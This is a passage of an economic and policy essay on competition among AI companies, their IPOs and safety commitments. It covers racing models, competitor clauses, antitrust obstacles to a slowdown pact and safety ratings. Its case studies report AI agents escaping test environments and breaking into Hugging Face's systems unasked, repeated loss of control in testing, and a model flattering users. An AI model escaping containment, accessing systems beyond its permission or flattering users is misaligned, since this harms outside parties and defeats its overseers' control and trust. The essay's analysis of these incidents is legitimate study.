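The company earns more by cutting tests whatever its rival does. If the rival's profits follow the same pattern, both cut and earn 60, although both would earn 100 by testing fully. Now suppose that lawsuits and lost customers lower the 110 to 90. If *p* is the chance that the rival tests fully, testing pays when

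100p + 40(1 − p) > 90p + 60(1 − p)

This works out to *p* > 2/3, so the company will now test if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If it would also lose less by being the only careful company, so that the 40 becomes 50, it needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure.

Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation easier. Trust raises *p*. The others change the four profits in the table: companies gain more when both are careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and do worse when both are careless. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats today can expect its rival to retaliate. But Askell and colleagues accepted that real companies may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement, and that a company can neglect safety without deciding to.

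### What a listing adds

Quarterly results let investors compare a listed company with its rivals, though they could already make rough comparisons when Anthropic was private. Based on its published growth figures, Anthropic's revenue was a little under $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the $5.7 billion reported for OpenAI. The comparison is still incomplete because OpenAI doesn't have to publish accounts and Alphabet earns most of its money from other products.

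In Stein's model, managers are tempted to sacrifice future profit to impress investors now, and better comparisons between companies could strengthen that temptation. A rival's results help investors distinguish an industry-wide chip shortage from a problem at one company, so they can treat any remaining surprise as stronger evidence about that company. In the earlier example, where α₀ was 0.2, an unexpected dollar of profit added $3 to the value of the shares. If rivals' figures removed half of the variance caused by temporary luck, α₀ would rise to about 0.27, and the same dollar would add about $3.70.

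The same comparisons would protect a company that slowed down along with its rivals. If every developer reported weaker growth in the same quarter, investors would have less reason to blame any one company's managers.

Anthropic can use the money it raised when it listed to buy chips and hire researchers, which would make it more capable. In the version of the race where everyone knows everyone's capability, extra money makes the race safer if it lengthens the leader's lead, and more dangerous if it helps a follower catch up. Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's models were better than Anthropic's for a time in 2026 suggests that the lead is small and can change hands, so Anthropic's money could make the race either safer or more dangerous. If OpenAI later raises a similar sum, the gap may not change.

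Cash also makes it easier for a company to be careful when its rivals are not, which corresponds to raising the 40 in the profit table. A listing brings in index funds that own several developers. These funds resemble teams with no hostility toward each other, which choose complete safety in the simplest version of the race model. But managers and staff make the release decisions, and they hold most of their shares in one company.

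### Rivalry written into safety policy

The strongest evidence that competition was already intense is in the companies' own safety frameworks, where three of the leading developers have written that they may do less on safety if others do less.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the danger to the world, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to it. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

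Google DeepMind's clause dates from February 2025. In its framework, the company describes certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argues that some protections do society much less good unless every developer with a similarly dangerous model uses them. For example, securing one company's model achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one from a rival.

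Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. In October 2024, a footnote extended the exception to cases where another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in such a case, because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

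A new version in February 2026 went further and dropped Anthropic's commitment to stop training models that it couldn't make safe enough. The company would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

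The companies are partly right, since a safeguard can lose much of its value once an equally dangerous model is available without one. But if several companies reason this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than that developer would slow the decline but not stop it, because a company can do slightly better than a rival that has almost no safeguards. A conditional policy can also encourage restraint if rivals know that weakening their own safeguards will lead others to do the same. This would work only if companies could see each other's safeguards clearly and cared about the consequences of releasing even one poorly safeguarded model.

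### Was the race as fierce in private?

Anthropic adopted all of these clauses before it listed, and OpenAI was private when it wrote its own. Google DeepMind's parent company has been listed since 2004, yet Google DeepMind's clause appeared within months of the others. If shareholders' demands were the main cause, the listed company would probably have moved first or gone furthest. The dates fit better with rivalry among all three companies, regardless of who owned them.

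In July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private, 1,171 people working at frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development.

A listing could still make a difference. Anthropic's framework changed about three months before the company confidentially filed its IPO papers, and private investors were already judging its growth against OpenAI's. A better test would be whether Anthropic uses its competitor clause more readily now when a similar rival release threatens a quarter's results. Two weeks of trading is too little to tell. The existing evidence supports the smaller claim that a listing could intensify a race already under way.

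### Amodei's call to slow down together

Companies that fear slowing down alone could all slow down at once. Amodei (2026) called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

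He didn't propose to stop training models. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
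3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei argued that the proposed pact would buy time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic could delay a model without falling behind OpenAI, because OpenAI would be delaying too.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, quickly agreed with Amodei, but that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers use, opposed a slowdown. A slowdown could reduce its sales, though that doesn't make its objection wrong.

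Until one of the companies held back a model, they had given up nothing by supporting a slowdown. A company that has fallen behind, as Anthropic may have, also has the most to gain if everyone slows down. But Amodei appealed for a slowdown two months before selling shares at a price that depended on rapid growth. A chief executive thinking only of the IPO would more likely have kept quiet.

### Could companies slow down without being forced?

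Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two companies that care only about profit would choose to hold back. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and safety research advances at a slower, steady speed *g*. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

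Suppose the companies start level with each other and with safety research. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profit, *m* the rate at which each company's profit grows when both go at full speed, and λ the yearly risk of disaster while they race. In the simplest case, where λ is constant, each dollar of current profit makes a company worth

racing: 1/(r − m + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − gm)

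Pacing, or advancing only as fast as safety research, is worth more to both companies than racing when λ > (1 − *g*)*m*. Here λ is the yearly risk of losing everything by racing, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and *m* is the yearly profit growth from racing. If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, pacing is better once the yearly risk exceeds 5%, because racing adds five percentage points more growth a year than pacing.

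Fudenberg and Koh found that when the risk is low, both companies race, and when it is high enough, racing can't last. In between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each company expects from the other. A company in the lead can make the world safer by stopping alone, but one that is level with a racing rival can't, because the rival still sets the frontier. Anthropic's condition that it must lead the race before it would consider delaying follows much the same logic.

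In the model, a lower discount rate favors pacing, because a company that values distant profits has more to lose from a disaster. An IPO could therefore encourage or discourage pacing. Cheaper capital lowers the return a company needs, but managers who plan to sell shares soon may give little weight to later profits.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, and a company could build a lead during that time without its rival noticing. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can match a rival's restraint or punish it for speeding up, so they need to see what it is doing. Quarterly accounts show revenue but little about unreleased models. Amodei's embedded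 evaluators might provide the missing information.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, companies race however large the possible catastrophe, because the winner gains so much and waiting doesn't protect a company from the catastrophe if its rival goes ahead. The two papers differ partly in how they model the race. A company that makes one irreversible decision to release a decisive system can't respond to its rival afterwards. If companies keep releasing new models, they have more opportunities to match each other's restraint.

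### The competition-law obstacle

American competition law limits what the companies can agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A promise by rivals to release better products more slowly could be legally risky because it resembles a limit on output.

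Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June. Felstead (2026) warned at the time, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that competition law might prevent it. In a September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

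On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for an injunction and triple damages. Their complaint relied on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They treated Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also used his call for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, Stan reported. They didn't allege that the safety concerns were fake.

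The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because a statement of general support isn't an agreement to delay particular models. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers cautious. A listing adds another risk, because managers of listed companies regularly answer analysts' questions about rivals. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, of using an earnings call to invite its only competitor to end a price war. An AI executive who told analysts "we will wait if OpenAI waits" could face a similar accusation.

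AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", meaning building barriers that keep smaller rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

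It is reasonable to be suspicious when companies agree to improve their products more slowly, because such agreements can save them money and leave customers with worse models, even if they also reduce the danger. One lawyer consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing in part that low bids led to unsafe work. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Most of the experts consulted opposed a special antitrust exemption, but many wanted the government to explain what companies may do, for example by reviewing a proposed agreement in advance.

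Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their joint safety work. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. Sharing methods for testing models is easier to defend than agreeing not to release a model before a set date. A company can also lawfully decide on its own to delay a release, but it would then fear being overtaken by rivals again.

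### Where the plan stood in December

By early December, Amodei was asking Congress for rules that would bind every frontier company. In a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he proposed required risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. With a law, companies wouldn't have to make a private agreement or trust each other to keep it.

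Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agreed that it sometimes had, but said it had not always done so. He also questioned whether Anthropic needs to lead, since a company can set an example on safety from second place. If he is right, the company could accept a longer delay than its competitor clause implies, though it would still have to explain slower growth to its new shareholders.

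A voluntary pact between AI companies would need someone to enforce it. Askell and colleagues compared self-regulation programs in the American nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear program is generally considered more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. AI companies that break a pact might lose only their rivals' trust, which may not be enough to deter them when a release is worth billions of dollars.

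Anthropic and OpenAI are sharing data on how fast their models are improving, but they disagree about how to measure that speed and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). The shared data could make it harder for either company to build a lead in secret. But until they agree on when to slow down, a company that delays a model for more tests still has to assume that the other may release one in the meantime.

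## Cases in which AI companies rushed, cut or kept safety work

Most of what outsiders know about hurried testing at AI companies comes from employees who complained to journalists, and much of what they know about restraint comes from the companies themselves. Employees rarely contact reporters about thorough testing, and companies have good commercial reasons to publicize models they held back. Nobody can tell from such cases how often managers cut safety work, but several are detailed enough to show how managers responded to warnings.

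### Google and OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

Google had been a listed company for 18 years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a competing chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Bloomberg reported a month later, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees, that staff had called Bard "a pathological liar" before the launch and found that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane. According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI ethics reviews, overruled members of her team who had judged that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited launch labeled as an experiment.

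On either account, the reviewers could object but couldn't stop the release. Alphabet had earned about $60 billion the year before, so it could afford to wait. Its managers seem to have worried more about losing users to ChatGPT than about one quarter's profit. But its shares had already fallen in February, after Bard made a factual error in a demonstration.

OpenAI was private when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI's testers had been under pressure to finish checking the model for catastrophic dangers in one week, and that managers had planned the launch party before they knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of the testing team acknowledged that the schedule had been tight but thought a week had been enough. OpenAI denied cutting corners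 but said the launch had been stressful. It published the model's system card in August, almost three months after the release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for testing that had once taken months. Some had less than a week with o3, which the company was about to release. GPT-4 had about six months of testing, and one of its testers said that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, wrote days later that it had had relatively little time with o3. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster, which is plausible for known dangers. Automated tests are less likely to find dangers that nobody has thought of, which seem to be the kind that took two months to find in GPT-4.

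Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's own account in May, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and managers went ahead. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release and said it had made the wrong call. It promised to let behavioral problems block future launches even when the measurements looked good.

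The New York Times later reported that people in the trial had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Managers at OpenAI therefore had to choose, as Holmstrom and Milgrom described, between a result they could measure and one they couldn't. They had no shareholders' forecast to meet and, as far as anyone has reported, no fixed deadline.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before it published the model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports on significant new models. Outside experts found the card short on detail. Google said that it had tested the model before releasing it. It called the release "experimental" and planned to publish the card once the model was generally available, but it began charging developers for the model before the card appeared. The delay in publishing the card doesn't prove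 that the testing was late.

### Grok before and after SpaceX's listing

xAI built the most permissive features of its chatbot, Grok, while it was a private company. They included an "Unhinged" voice mode and a "Spicy" mode for making images and video. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, gave a commercial reason for such features: xAI relies heavily on advertising, which requires people to keep using the chatbot, and a less constrained chatbot holds their attention better. Adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to a report that Bell (2026) described in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*. If that figure is right, a strict filter would have threatened most of Grok's use.

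xAI was also slow to publish its safety work. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework, and in July it released Grok 4 without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the company in public. It published both documents in August, about six weeks after the model.

Around the end of 2025, users of Musk's social network X had Grok alter photographs of real people to undress or sexualize them. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) relayed an estimate that Grok made three million sexualized images in ten days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. Virginia's attorney general later cited this estimate in court. In January 2026 Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. X then limited image generation on the network to paying users and blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.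 By then, regulators in several countries had begun to investigate.

SpaceX merged with xAI the following month and prepared to list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives outside experts' grades for nine AI companies, based on evidence collected up to 3 June, nine days before SpaceX's shares began trading. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F. Its score was 0.65, down from 1.23 out of a possible 4.3 a year earlier in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that tied the results of danger tests to decisions about release. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the institute's survey.

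The day before trading began, Mullick (2026) reported another complaint from inside the company, a former xAI engineer's still unproven allegation that he was fired after raising safety concerns about Grok. SpaceX disclosed the permissive modes to investors in its prospectus, which, as Gadinis noted, described them as "intended to provide users with greater flexibility and control".

The record since the listing is mixed. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July and another model in September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) credits the September model with improved safeguards. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexualized images. They claim the company designed Grok's "spicy mode" to produce them, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).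 On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that they had ignored staff warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

These lawsuits don't show that the listing made Grok less safe. The images in Virginia's estimate date from at least five months before the IPO, when xAI was private, and most of the fall in xAI's safety grade also came before the IPO. The listing may have changed who pays for decisions that managers made before it, because anyone who now owns SpaceX shares bears part of the cost. What the managers do with the permissive modes over the next year should make it easier to judge whether this makes them more careful.

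### OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked the agent to do either. OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were leaving their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). According to the company's own technical report in August, staff had seen models escaping in late May and had let the evaluation run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

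About eight weeks passed between that decision and the announcement. During that time, OpenAI filed its preliminary IPO papers and released a new model, GPT-5.6, to the public on 9 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the release followed a preview that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit to trusted partners. The company was busy and competing hard with Anthropic, but these dates don't establish that anyone kept the evaluation going to protect a launch or a share sale. Staff may simply have underestimated the danger.

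After the break-in, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a time, and it now monitors models across most uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the changes both to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model the company was preparing, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its safety framework. A pause in training sets a company back far more than a late system card does, so OpenAI was willing to give up some speed once the danger was public.

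California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), Bonta alleged that OpenAI officials had told his office the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to give full details. He also alleged that OpenAI put safeguards on the models it released but deliberately left them off while training and experimenting with new ones.

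If he is right, the company put its safety effort where customers could see it. People who pay for ChatGPT notice when the released model misbehaves, but they can't see what happens in a research environment, and neither could shareholders.

California Attorney General Bonta wrote in a newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Florida had made much the same accusation in June, about risks to people who used ChatGPT, in what its attorney general called the first such lawsuit by a state (Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026)). Both attorneys general are elected politicians arguing a case, and no court has tested either claim yet. The evidence that OpenAI saw a warning and carried on is much stronger, because the company reported it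 itself.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had found, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His argument has some support, because Anthropic announced at about the same time that its own models had also left a test environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it too paused some evaluations. Both companies were private. But a shared problem doesn't explain why OpenAI let its evaluation run in May.

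Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which OpenAI took in about every five minutes in the first quarter of 2026. A court could count far more violations, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines.

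### An Anthropic researcher resigns

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

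One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Senior employees don't usually say this about their employer ten weeks before it sells shares. It also counts slightly in Anthropic's favor that Hubinger could say this and keep saying it as an employee, since a company determined to protect its share sale might have tried to silence him.

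Coxon's warning is evidence about Anthropic's priorities, but outsiders can't check his accusation because he didn't name a skipped test or an early release in the posts that Huamani quoted. He may also have believed that Anthropic followed its own safety rules faithfully but that the rules were far from enough. In that case, more time for each test would not have satisfied him.

He blamed competition and also OpenAI, which had no listing planned for that year, so his account gives little support to the idea that Anthropic's coming IPO was the main cause. The IPO may still have made matters worse, because a company about to publish its growth figures would have another reason not to fall behind.

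Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his call for every company to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access. He didn't describe the commitment as a reply to Coxon, and such a plan usually takes more than four days to prepare, but the attention to the resignation may have made it harder to put off.

### What Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos

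In April 2026, less than two months before submitting its draft IPO papers, Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Mythos, to the general public. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. It had found thousands of them, in almost every major operating system and web browser, and some of its runs cost less than $50. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organizations so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar.

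Anthropic clearly withheld the model, because customers couldn't buy it, but how much revenue it lost by doing so is harder to establish. In a letter at the front of Anthropic's prospectus, the founders wrote that they had held the model back until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis quoted the passage as part of the company's pitch to investors. The passage carries more weight than an ordinary advertisement because a company can face legal claims over false statements in its prospectus. But "substantial" is so vague that it would be difficult to disprove.

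Anthropic's revenue rose from a little under $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.5 billion in the second, when it was withholding Mythos. The founders could still be right, because revenue might have grown faster with the model on sale. If a wide release would have added a tenth to second-quarter revenue, withholding the model cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in sales.

Anthropic may also have had self-interested reasons for holding the model back, though these would not make its restraint worthless to the public. It sells mainly to banks, insurers, drug companies and other large businesses, which have a lot to lose from a wave of cyberattacks and some reason to reward a supplier that prevents one. Anthropic also told potential customers and investors, through the announcement, that it had a model too powerful to sell. Computing power was so short by the third quarter that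 the company might have struggled to serve a very large model to everyone who wanted it.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. The government later lifted the restrictions. During those weeks the delay was no longer Anthropic's choice, so current or future shareholders could hardly have blamed the company's managers for it.

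Anthropic had also lost a Pentagon contract earlier in the year because it refused to let the military use its model without limits. The company was concerned about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists later asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a military strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, and he said he didn't know how the system had been used. A contractual restriction is of limited value if the company can't see whether the customer follows it.

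### Why OpenAI has not listed

In September, Sam Altman told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". No other head of a large AI company had given this reason for staying private. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI had work to do on safety and with governments, and that he was happy to do it "as a private company".

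OpenAI or people close to it gave two other explanations for delaying its listing to 2027 before citing safety. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) traces the 2027 date back several months. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, first told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, when it was ready. In June, Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower valuation and was holding out for $1 trillion.

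Market conditions were a good reason to wait that summer. SpaceX's shares jumped after its IPO and then fell quickly, and Ma noted that the New York Times had reported this as a leading consideration for OpenAI. War with Iran had pushed up oil prices and inflation forecasts. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed between June and September, gave Altman a new reason to wait. A company can have several reasons at once, so, as Stan pointed out, the earlier explanations don't make the safety explanation false.

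It is difficult to know what OpenAI gave up by waiting to list, because putting safety first cost it nothing if it would have waited for a better price anyway. Its choice will be more revealing once it can get a good price. Investors bought Anthropic's record offering in November, so OpenAI can probably find buyers for its own shares in 2027. Altman's explanation will look much more credible than it does now if OpenAI then stays private because its safety work isn't finished, but it will look like a convenient one if the company lists as soon as it can get $1 trillion.

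Postponing an IPO gives managers more freedom to delay a model without explaining themselves to the market, but it isn't safety work in itself, and managers may not use that freedom. In the week of the interview, Altman told staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. But the Hugging Face incident happened at a company with no public shareholders.

### Listed and private companies in the safety ratings

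The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts graded AI companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, on a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C.

| Company | Score | Grade | Listed on 3 June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | No (listed in November) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes, through Alphabet |
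| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes, since January |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Yes, through Alibaba |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No (listed nine days later with SpaceX) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The four listed companies score 1.27 on average and the five private ones 1.28, but two of the private companies have since listed. Grouping the companies by their status in December, with the same scores and evidence, gives averages of 1.40 for listed companies and 1.03 for private ones. The similar averages in the first grouping are therefore weak evidence that listing makes no difference.

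The comparison between listed and private companies also depends on the country. Among companies with American owners, the private ones averaged higher, at 1.86 against 1.67 for the listed ones. In China, the two listed companies each scored almost 0.9, while the private DeepSeek scored 0.47. There are only nine companies, and their scores vary widely. Even if they were a random sample of AI companies, their scores would be consistent with listing having an effect of more than a full letter grade in either direction.

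The companies are far from a random sample. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic largely because they were worried about safety, which probably explains more of its score than its ownership in June does. Google DeepMind can draw on the profits of a huge advertising business. The Chinese companies work under different laws, which the reviewers thought partly explained their grades. To isolate the effect of listing, a researcher would need to compare companies that differed only in who could buy their shares.

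The scores measure openness as well as safety. The institute relied mainly on what companies had published, and acknowledged that it couldn't verify their claims or always tell poor practice from poor disclosure. One indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, which four of the nine didn't do. Another gives credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. If a listing leads a company to publish more, its score could rise without any change in its testing.

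Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. Zhipu is the only company that the institute has graded both before and after an IPO. It received an F in July 2025, a D that December and a D− in July 2026, six months after it listed in Hong Kong. Whether its grade rose or fell around the listing depends on which earlier grade is used for comparison. DeepSeek and xAI, which were both private, also declined between the last two gradings, from a D to an F, so tougher grading or two newly added indicators may explain Zhipu's decline.

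The reviewers also criticized Meta and the three companies that had adopted competitor clauses for weakening promises to pause development. In June, two of the four companies were listed and two were private.

Anthropic's listing will soon allow a better comparison. Researchers could subtract the change in OpenAI's score from the change in Anthropic's over the same months after the listing, which would remove anything that affected both companies equally, such as a new law or a stricter panel. If Anthropic's score fell by 0.3 and OpenAI's by 0.2, the listing might explain the remaining 0.1. But a difference that small would mean little, because Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.25 in a year without any change in ownership. Larger effects might take several editions to appear, and OpenAI may also be listed by then.

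## How investors have reacted to safety news

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment, and the company's shares rose almost 16% that day. The rise may partly reassure managers who expect investors to punish caution, though investors had other reasons to buy that day. They might also respond differently to other safety news. An industry-wide slowdown would leave no company behind its rivals and might save them all money on chips. An accident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new rules, some of which would also apply to competitors.

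### Measuring the reaction to one piece of news

Economists usually measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's move on the day of the news with the move they would have predicted from the market that day:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

AR is the abnormal return, R is the share's actual return and Rₘ is the market's return. β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is the share's usual daily drift, which is close to zero. Researchers estimate α and β from several months of earlier trading.

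On 30 November Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% and the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic had traded on only six earlier days, too few to estimate β, the stock's sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return was about 14.4% if β is 1 and about 13% if β is 2, so the market clearly explains little of the rise.

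An abnormal return also reflects everything else investors learned about the company that day. Suppose a delay lowers a company's value by 2%, and other news about the company moves its shares with a standard deviation of 5% a day. The abnormal return on the day of the announcement would fall between −12% and +8% in 95% of cases and would be positive about a third of the time. A researcher would need about 50 such delays for a good chance of detecting the loss.

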